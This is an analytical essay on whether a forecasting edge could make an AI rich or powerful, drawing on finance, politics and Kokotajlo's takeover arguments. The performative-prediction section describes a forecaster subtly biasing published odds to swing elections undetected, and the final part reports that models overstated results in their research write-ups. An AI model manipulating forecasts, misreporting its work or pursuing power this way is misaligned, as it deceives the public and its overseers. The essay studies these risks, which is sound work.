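An AI that wins 51% of the time trading every share in the world would earn about as much as a small business. In Blume and Easley's model, however, a trader with the same success rate eventually gains almost the whole market.

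These figures are rough. A trader who buys gradually pays about two thirds of the final impact on average, which would raise the profits to 2.25 times those in the table. Good execution can lower costs further, and Campbell Harvey, a finance professor who advised Cornell, suspects that Renaissance is exceptionally good at it. Medallion earned billions of dollars a year, far more than the table shows for a trader who is right 50.75% of the time. So under these assumptions, Mercer's figure, if he gave it, can't be the accuracy of Medallion's daily forecasts. It might instead describe the small individual trades the fund used to carry out its decisions.

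### Why skill rarely makes investors rich

In 2004 the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green showed why investors tend to fail when they try to find the next Medallion and put money in it, even when some managers are skilled. In their model, investors learn who is skilled from past returns and move their money to the best funds. As a fund grows, its manager runs out of good trades. Investors keep adding money until they can expect no more, after fees, than they would get from an index fund with similar risk.

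Suppose a manager can beat the index by 5% on the first dollar, and the advantage falls by one percentage point for every $1 billion under active management. The manager earns most by actively trading $2.5 billion, which brings in $62.5 million a year above the index. If the fee is 1%, investors will keep adding money until the fund holds $6.25 billion and fees equal that whole $62.5 million. The manager puts the other $3.75 billion in the index. After fees, investors earn only the index return, even though the manager is as skilled as before.

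Average returns to investors can therefore hide a forecasting edge. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen later measured the money that US mutual funds gained from markets before fees, instead of percentage returns, and found that the average fund added about $3 million a year. That is evidence of some skill, but not of enough to dominate a market.

Renaissance avoided the process in Berk and Green's model by refusing outside money and keeping the profits for its employees. D.E. Shaw, another firm that trades with computer models, used to limit the size of its funds by returning profits to investors. Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw pauses cash returns despite double-digit gains in 2025* reports that it suspended the practice after its two main funds gained about 18.5% and 28.2%. The firm may have found more trades worth making, which would mean that capacity can rise, but both funds stayed closed to new investors.

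An AI with its own money could do as Renaissance did. But if a company owns the AI and sells access to it, most of the profit may go to the company or its customers, and the AI may gain no resources.

### AI traders in 2025 and 2026

Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting startup Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Hindustan Times calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The money grew about 55,000-fold, doubling roughly every two weeks. A bettor who wins 55% of even-odds bets and sizes them by the Kelly criterion would need about 2,200 bets to match that growth, or about ten a day for seven months.

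Astral Codex Ten reports that Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by a similar factor again, which would have made him worth over $100 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. A person might spend hours finding a mispriced market and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week, but it can still place only a small bet in each.

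At fair odds, a gambler's chance of ever multiplying their money by N is at most 1/N, so someone who is only guessing has at most a 1-in-55,000 chance of matching Summer by luck. But if a million people tried with the boldest possible strategy, about 18 could succeed. Most people on Kalshi don't bet that way, and fees make success less likely, but reporters write mainly about the winners.

Preseen's results elsewhere make skill more likely. Its AI came third in the spring Metaculus Cup and beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance. A complete list of Summer's bets, with the prices he paid, would be better evidence than either result.

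FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the summer cup, has had more modest results. It started a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi in June 2026 and was up 6% by September. That is a good return for three months, but a trader with no edge who made 100 even-odds bets of $1,000 each would gain at least $6,000 about 31% of the time. FutureSearch also told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which is designed so that its returns don't depend on whether the overall market rises or falls. Sustaining that for several years with a large sum would be much stronger evidence than the Kalshi result.

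Contests that publish every entrant's result show the losers as well as the winners. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two and a half weeks. All six received the same instructions and data.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
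| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

The average model lost 28% of its money. Even the winner's profit is weak evidence of skill, because if six unskilled traders each had a 30% chance of making a profit, at least one of them would do so 88% of the time. The models could also borrow to make larger bets, which increased both gains and losses. In a second round with US shares, only an unreleased version of Grok made an overall profit. These were general models from 2025 without much help, so we can't infer from their losses what the specialized forecasters of late 2026 could earn. But the results do show that a model can explain a trade very well and still lose most of its money in a few weeks.

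A larger test is a fund at the investment firm Bridgewater that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund has raised over $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025. A fund at AQR, a rival that also relies on computer models, gained 19.6% that year. One year of returns can't establish which firm forecasts better, especially if the funds took different amounts of risk, but Bridgewater's fund had no large lead over its competitors.

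### How fast rivals remove an edge

The founder of Preseen met competition within months. In older markets, researchers can measure how quickly an edge fades.

In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academics had reported as predictors of share returns. Profits from these patterns were 26% lower in the years just after the original study periods, and 58% lower after publication. Part of the first drop probably came from patterns that had only looked profitable by chance. The further drop after publication suggests that traders read the papers and began using the patterns. Some profit remained, perhaps because some of these trades are risky or expensive to carry out.

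Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tracked a simple strategy that bought shares that had recently done badly and sold those that had done well, expecting prices to partly reverse. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, halving about every three and a half years. In August 2007, many funds with similar strategies lost heavily within days. Khandani and Lo suspect that one large fund had to sell quickly, which hurt everyone who held the same shares. Copying a strategy therefore reduces its profit and makes it riskier to use.

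The closest evidence about AI comes from Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang, who had ChatGPT classify news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares and then simulated trades based on the answers. The ratio of the strategy's return to its variability fell from about 6.5 in late 2021 to about 1.2 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang link the decline to the spread of language models among investors. But the ratio had already fallen to about 3.7 in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year, so something else must have caused much of the early decline.

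The Medallion fund is the main exception, and other firms have tried and failed to reproduce its returns. Harvey credits its long success partly to low staff turnover, since people who leave a hedge fund take ideas with them. In 2020, however, he expected better machine learning and cheaper data to eventually let rivals work out its methods.

Secrecy may be harder for an AI forecaster built on a model that anyone can rent. Its makers may also prefer to sell the forecasts. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, says hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and he expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. Toby Shevlane of Mantic, another forecasting startup, says some of its customers already use its AI in their trading decisions. A company with limited capital can earn more by selling forecasts than by trading on them itself, but each new customer who acts on a forecast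 leaves less profit for the others.

Profits that start at $12 billion a year add up to about $60 billion over all time if they halve every three and a half years, but only about $8 billion if they halve every six months. An AI could keep earning by finding new edges as old ones disappear, as Medallion apparently did, but that would require a lasting lead in research, a much larger advantage than slightly better forecasts today.

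### Longer bets and borrowed money

An AI could profitably trade much larger amounts on slow forecasts than on fast ones. If its edge were 5% over a year instead of 0.5% over a day, the most profitable order under the same price-impact formula would rise from 2.8% of one day's volume to 2.8 days' worth. Used once a year on every stock in a market that trades $1 trillion a day, this edge would earn about $46 billion, nearly four times what the daily edge would earn in a year. But the AI would need positions worth $2.8 trillion. It would also make far fewer independent bets, so a bad year would be much more likely.

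A trader with a good long-range forecast and too little money will be tempted to borrow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, borrowed on a huge scale at Situational Awareness, a human-run hedge fund that bet on the growth of AI. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* reports that the fund grew from less than $1 billion when it began in early 2025 to around $45 billion by the start of July 2026. Much of that growth may have been new investors' money, but The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* also gives a reported gain of 439% for the first half of 2026.

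Then AI shares fell, and the fund lost 67% in July. News Anyway reports that its borrowing had reached 400%. A fund whose holdings are worth four times its own money loses everything if those holdings fall by a quarter. The banks demanded more cash, and Situational Awareness had to sell most of its public shares to its larger rival Citadel. According to 张 in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, it sold about $16 billion of holdings at a discount in less than 36 hours. Some of the shares rebounded soon afterwards.

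Aschenbrenner had predicted a boom in chips, data centers and power plants, and it was happening. Betting on it had left his fund up about 80% for the year, even after the crash. But under Kelly's formula, betting too much lowers long-run growth even when the forecast is right, and a lender can force a sale long before a correct long-range forecast pays off.

The fund's size also made it a target. Aschenbrenner told investors that shares publicly linked to the fund came under extra selling pressure, and compared the result to a bank run. Even Jane Street, a skilled trading firm that handles thousands of trades within milliseconds, reported a loss connected with Situational Awareness, according to Fortune (2026). An AI with large, recognizable positions would have to forecast how rivals will trade against it, as well as what the companies are worth.

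### How far trading alone could go

The world's private wealth totals very roughly $500 trillion. The table compares this with the largest sums in these cases and with what the price-impact formula allows for an AI that wins 60% of its daily share trades.

| Case | Amount | Share of world wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Preseen founder's Kalshi account | $1.9 million | 1 part in 260 million |
| Situational Awareness at its peak | $45 billion | 1 part in 11,000 |
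| Medallion's profits, 1988 to 2019 | $100 billion | 1 part in 5,000 |
| AI with a 60% win rate, edge halves every 3.5 years | $60 billion | 1 part in 8,000 |
| The same AI for 50 years, edge never fades | $580 billion | 1 part in 860 |

Including other markets would raise the last two figures. Currencies trade around $10 trillion a day, though their prices move much less than share prices. If daily volatility is 0.5% and the edge shrinks in proportion, the formula adds about $29 billion a year. Over 50 years the AI would make about $2 trillion, or 0.4% of today's world wealth. That still assumes no rival copies it and the people who lose this money every year keep trading.

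The AI could also invest its profits in ordinary shares, but the average return would only let it keep pace with other investors.

Summer multiplied his money by about 50,000 in seven months, ending with $1.9 million. Medallion's $100 billion is about 50,000 times that, and took three decades to earn. The wealth of the whole world is about 5,000 times larger still, and no trader has come close to that. A small forecasting edge could plausibly make an AI as rich as the most successful hedge fund, but it would have to do something other than trade to own a large part of the world. It might not need to own that much to shape long-term outcomes, since $100 billion is several times what any election has cost.

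## Cases from politics and technology

A few traders have made enough money to matter in politics, and a few companies and countries have gained power from an early lead in technology. We can use these cases to test the later steps of the claim, that resources bring lasting influence and that this influence pushes events the intended way. But such cases make foresight look more powerful than it was, because people remember the successes and already know the outcomes.

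In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, then asked how likely each ending would have seemed beforehand. People tended to rate the ending they had been told as more likely. A historian who knows that a risky decision turned out well has the same problem when judging how wise it was.

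People also forget failures, much as the news rarely covers unlucky traders. The financier George Soros is famous for making about $1 billion in 1992 by betting that the British pound would fall, but far fewer people remember that he lost about $600 million on the Japanese yen in 1994.

### Trading fortunes in politics

Soros has given more than $32 billion to his Open Society Foundations, which support liberal causes around the world. He has spent much less on elections. In 2004 he gave about $27 million to groups trying to deny George W. Bush a second term, but Bush was re-elected. In 2017 he spent more than $1.4 million supporting Larry Krasner, who won the race for district attorney of Philadelphia. That much money has more effect in a local race, though Krasner might have won without it.

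Soros's money has also had effects he didn't want. In 1989 his foundation paid for Viktor Orbán, then a young Hungarian activist, to study at Oxford. As prime minister, Orbán later campaigned against Soros, and a law his government passed in 2017 led the university Soros had founded in Budapest to move most of its teaching to Vienna. Among the many people it funded, the foundation had picked out a future prime minister years before he took office, but his government then worked against its aims.

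Robert Mercer and Jim Simons both got rich from Renaissance and its Medallion fund, but they backed opposite sides in the 2016 election. Mercer gave about $22.5 million in disclosed donations to Republicans. Of this, $13.5 million went to a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The super PAC supported Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination to Donald Trump. Simons gave at least $7 million to the main super PAC supporting Hillary Clinton. Profits from the same forecasting edge funded both sides, so some of the money canceled out.

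After Cruz lost, Mercer switched to Trump. He had already invested in Breitbart News, a right-wing website whose chairman, Steve Bannon, took charge of Trump's campaign in August 2016. Kellyanne Conway, who had led Mercer's super PAC, became campaign manager. Mercer may have gained more influence by supporting these people for years than by buying advertisements, and he gained it after his first forecast, about Cruz, had failed. But according to Zuckerman's book about Renaissance, Simons worried about how Mercer's politics affected the firm and asked him to step down as co-chief executive in 2017.

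### What political money achieves

Candidates with more money usually win, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners. To separate these effects, the economist Steven Levitt compared US congressional races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. In his 1994 study, an extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by at most about a third of a percentage point. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate was that these had zero effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

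Getting supporters to vote is easier than changing minds. Field experiments suggest that a well-run effort can bring out one extra voter for between $30 and a few hundred dollars. Trump won in 2016 because of a combined lead of about 78,000 votes in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. At $200 a vote, closing that gap would have cost about $16 million, less than Mercer gave. Clinton and her allies spent nearly twice as much as Trump's side, so they could easily have afforded it, but they lacked a good forecast of which states would decide the election. This may be the best argument that a small foresight advantage could matter in politics. However, it relies on hindsight about the three states, and Trump's side would have responded if it had noticed the extra spending.

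Money also buys access to people already in office. In another experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the group said the supporters were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend.

Companies can profit hugely from narrow rules that few voters notice. A 2009 study of a US tax break found that firms saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for it. That campaign succeeded, though, and the average return across all lobbying campaigns must be far lower. An AI that had made a fortune from trading could probably win favors like this. Keeping a country on a chosen course for decades would be much harder, because any rich opponent could fund the other side.

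### How clever are people in power?

Instead of seeking money, an AI might seek a position of leadership or advise someone who has one. Whether better judgment would help it depends partly on what intelligence contributes to leadership, and Sweden has unusually good data on this. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched politicians and members of other professions to their results on the tests that the Swedish military gave nearly all young men at about 18. The military scored cognitive ability and leadership potential from 1 to 9. The average man scored a little over 5 on each, with a standard deviation of 1.9 for cognitive ability and 1.7 for leadership potential.

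| Men working in 2011 as | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councilors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

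Barak and Edelman use these figures to argue that intelligence helps only a little with long-term decisions. Doctors, who mostly make decisions over shorter periods, score higher than chief executives and earn much less. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. The chief executives of large companies are only about 0.84 standard deviations above average.

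But we should expect a low average if leadership takes many qualities. Suppose boards choose the most suitable man in every thousand, suitability follows a bell curve, and its correlation with cognitive ability is only 0.25. The chosen men would then average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, as the Swedish executives do. Yet a man two standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability would be about five times as likely to get the job as a man of average ability.

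Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, found something similar in data on 1.3 million Swedish men. They defined large companies by assets rather than staff. About 17% of these companies' chief executives were in the top 4% for cognitive ability, roughly four times as many as chance would predict. The typical large-company chief executive was in the top 17% for cognitive ability alone, but in the top 5% when it was combined with noncognitive ability and height. Even so, male managers who had a better combination than this but did not run a large company outnumbered large-company chief executives by over 100 to one. Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits seem necessary but not sufficient for the job.

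The test also can't show how many leaders come from the top 0.1%, because everyone in the top 4% scores 9. And the figures describe who took the job, which depends on who wanted it. According to Science Norway, the researchers suggest that many of the most intelligent people may not think a chief executive's pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty.

Barak and Edelman consider the objection that companies might do better with more intelligent chief executives. They reply that companies already pay chief executives so much that they would presumably hire more intelligent ones if it helped. This assumes that boards can tell who will do well, which is doubtful if Barak and Edelman are right that nobody can judge a ten-year strategy until it is over.

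Some evidence favors their view. Adams and colleagues found that the cognitive test scores of executives who had moved between companies explained very little of the differences in how they ran those companies. That correlation might be misleadingly low, however, because an executive with a modest score probably got the job by being unusually good at something else.

Dal Bó and colleagues see strong positive selection in the same data. Average scores rise from failed candidates for municipal councils to councilors, mayors and members of parliament, and politicians score higher than their own brothers. So intelligence seems to help people reach power, though other qualities matter more. An AI that surpassed people only at forecasting would have just one of the useful qualities, and might do better advising someone who already had the others. Swedish test scores can't show how much a leader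 would gain from an ability far beyond the human range.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A trusted forecaster can influence events just by publishing forecasts. If the forecaster says a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and his colleagues used the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that change what they predict. Economists had been studying the problem since at least the 1950s.

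Suppose donors and volunteers watch one forecaster closely. A candidate has a 20% chance of winning if the forecaster says 0%, and the chance rises by half a point for every point in the forecast:

chance of winning = 0.2 + 0.5 × forecast

Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is 20% plus half the probability given in a published forecast. The only accurate forecast is then 40%, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But the forecaster gets a better Brier score by saying 0%, because this lowers the candidate's chance to 20% and makes the result easier to predict. The expected score is then 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast (lower is better). An AI trained only to get good scores might therefore halve a candidate's chances without having any political aim.

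A forecaster that did want a particular outcome could influence it more subtly. If it said 35% instead of 40%, the candidate's chance would fall to 37.5%. The forecast would then be only 2.5 points off, and it would take about 1,500 similar forecasts before anyone could expect to distinguish the bias from luck. The forecaster in this example needs a reputation for accuracy, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than others. Real voters and donors surely respond less than this, partly because they see many forecasts, so the effect would be largest where everyone relied on the same one.

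Forecasts have probably changed at least one important decision. In October 2016, eleven days before the presidential election, FBI director James Comey told Congress that the bureau was reviewing newly found emails connected to Hillary Clinton. He later wrote that he may have put more weight on disclosing the review because he assumed she would win. The forecasters who had rated her the favorite didn't intend to influence him and could hardly have predicted that they would.

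### Why people ignore good forecasts

Good forecasts often have little effect. From late 2021 the US government warned publicly that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and it published intelligence partly to discourage the attack. Officials in France and Germany, both close US allies, doubted the warnings. Russia invaded anyway, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

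Human superforecasters are also hard to use for practical reasons, Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten. A client has to find them, agree on exactly what the question means, and persuade colleagues who have never heard of superforecasting. People also complain that a figure like 11% is too precise to be honest. He thinks they might accept the same figure from a machine, because they expect machines to talk that way from science fiction. A well-known AI brand would be easier to explain than a list of unfamiliar experts, and people might suspect it less of political bias.

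Alexander still doubts that AI forecasts will change policy much, since governments already keep policies that hardly any expert supports. He also describes resisting a forecast himself. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a particular kind of treaty to slow down AI, a goal his own movement was spending heavily on. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at. Superforecasters had done badly on AI, so his argument was reasonable, but people can find a reasonable argument against almost any forecast they dislike.

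Some governments and companies pay for AI forecasts. The Straits Times reports that the forecasting startup Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. Its co-founder Toby Shevlane says the most advanced systems can also write their own questions, which might reveal dangers that a client hadn't thought to ask about. None of these examples shows that a forecast changed a decision or improved its outcome.

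An AI's forecasts may have more power when nobody has to read them. In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue that forecasts gain influence when organizations connect them to alerts, queues and automatic responses. A hospital might use predicted risk to decide which patients its doctors see first, and an investigator's software might put some cases at the top of the list. By the time a person makes a decision, the forecast has already removed many of the options. Their theory has no data behind it, but it describes how forecasts could affect decisions even when a minister would ignore advice. The organization that sets the thresholds for these responses keeps most of this power, at least as long as its staff check them.

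### Can a modest technological lead become decisive?

Foresight about technology might bring power more directly, if it lets a company or country get ahead and stay there. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumes that AI will transform the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that even then there is at least a 30% chance one AI project could gain the ability to take over the world.

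His evidence is that in the last 300 years, several countries could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon made those obsolete too. Fighter planes improved so fast that a plane would probably keep beating opponents built 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He reasons that if a 30-year lead was decisive at that pace, a three-year lead would be enough with progress ten times faster, and a lead of about four months with progress 100 times faster. Technology companies sometimes have leads that long.

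A country needs more than advanced weapons to win such a war. Germany's army of 1939, which Kokotajlo imagines sending back to 1910, would soon have needed more fuel and spare parts than the world of 1910 could supply. Winning battles also may not bring lasting control. In 2001 the United States attacked Afghanistan's Taliban government, whose weapons mostly dated from the 1980s or earlier. It won within weeks and kept troops there for 20 years, but the Taliban then took power again.

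Size also matters. The countries in his examples already had a large share of the world's industry, while Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 was less than a thousandth of the world economy. But Kokotajlo has in mind a company, possibly one already controlled by its own AI, that takes over a government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting a state directly.

Kokotajlo himself made the most damaging reply. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, so they are three years behind. If everyone then starts discovering ideas ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. By his own rule, the project would still need a lead of about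 three years at that speed, so it has only a tenth of what it needs.

A project with a three-year lead could keep it if it discovered all its own ideas and shared none, because its stock of secret ideas would then grow as fast as progress did. But if 90% of its progress comes from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind pushing two cars. The car in front moves slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

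He still thinks that shorter leads become decisive as progress speeds up, and that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. The correction makes secrecy much more important than he first assumed. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had memorized how to build a cotton-spinning machine, left for the United States.

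### Small forces and large empires

In 2020 Kokotajlo used historical cases to argue that a small group with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his local allies had defeated the Aztec empire. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, and he captured several of the main ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

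The Spanish and Portuguese conquerors had better weapons than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly so, and Afonso's opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that experience explains the rest of their advantage. They had practiced this kind of conquest elsewhere, so they were better at judging whom to ally with and when they could break a promise. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived, and he succeeded by responding to events. When a Spanish army came to arrest him, for example, he defeated it and then recruited its soldiers. No long-range forecast could have produced his campaign, but good advice at each step would have been very valuable.

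One objection is that the conquistadors succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had first fled it, and it killed his allies too, but it caused chaos that he could exploit. Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that neither helped Afonso. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

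He also denies choosing only the successes, on the grounds that he predicted from the first two cases that he would find a third, and then found Afonso. But he was looking for another success. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons and much the same experience, and only four survived. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals. These failures make a small edge in skill look less reliable.

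The conquerors didn't keep much power. The Spanish crown soon took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, rival Spaniards killed Pizarro, and Portugal replaced Afonso shortly before he died. The conquests changed the world for centuries, but most of the lasting power went to Spain and Portugal.

### One lead that lasted and one that didn't

ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print circuits on computer chips. In the late 1990s it began developing a method that uses extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can print finer details. The light was so hard to produce and control that ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, eventually gave up. ASML kept going with money from its customers, including Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Chipmakers began mass production with the machines around 2019, and for years afterwards ASML was the only company able to sell them.

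ASML correctly judged that extreme ultraviolet lithography would work, although the industry had expected the machines in the mid-2000s, which was much too early. ASML's lead lasted because the machines depend on thousands of specialized parts and decades of practical knowledge that a rival can't easily copy from a blueprint. Early adoption also helped, as in Arthur's model of increasing returns. But ASML isn't free to use its position as it likes, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused to let it sell these machines to China.

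The United States lost its early lead in nuclear weapons much faster. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. Spies inside the American project helped the Soviets. Kokotajlo points out that catching up still took four years, which would be a very long time if AI were transforming the world.

American leaders also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. A CIA report dated September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. With a better forecast, American leaders would have known how little time they had, but they would still have had to decide what to do with it. Some people wanted to threaten the Soviet Union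 while it had no bomb, but American leaders were unwilling to risk another war.

### Judgment about what will work in AI research

In AI research, better forecasts might help to improve later forecasts. A laboratory has more ideas than it can test, so an AI that is good at predicting which experiments will succeed could help to build a successor that is better at predicting them. In battery research, better forecasts of which designs will work lead to better batteries, but they don't improve later forecasts much.

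Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year and 10% of them succeed. An AI that raises the success rate to 11% gives it 110 successes instead of 100, a gain of 10%. If this progress leads to a better AI that adds another 5%, the next one adds 2.5%, and so on, the gains add up to only 20%. If each gain is nine tenths of the one before, they add up to 100%. If the gains don't shrink at all, which is the same threshold as in Yudkowsky's reactor, progress keeps accelerating until something else runs out, such as chips or electricity.

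AI research also has fewer of the usual obstacles to foresight. A laboratory can run thousands of experiments, and many give results within days, so an AI can learn from its mistakes quickly. Much of the work has what Barak and Edelman call short-term goals, for which they expect AI to be most useful.

Epoch AI tested this kind of judgment in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Researchers had recently invented a better way of training AI models, and Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen it to devise a method as good. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A researcher who overstates results will choose the next experiment badly, because the choice relies on inaccurate results.

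Anthropic reported much faster change in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The two results are compatible. Research and development includes a great deal of programming, testing and analysis, which an AI can lead without inventing a new training method. If an AI finished its 26% of the work instantly, but people did the other 74% at their usual speed and the tasks had to be done in sequence, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast. If the AI's share were 90%, the process would be ten times as fast. Much therefore depends on whether people keep the work that requires judgment about what to try.

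Good judgment would not automatically give one laboratory a lasting lead, either. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better, though neither fully solved the task. Unlike the first two, they had the advantage of already having information about the human method.
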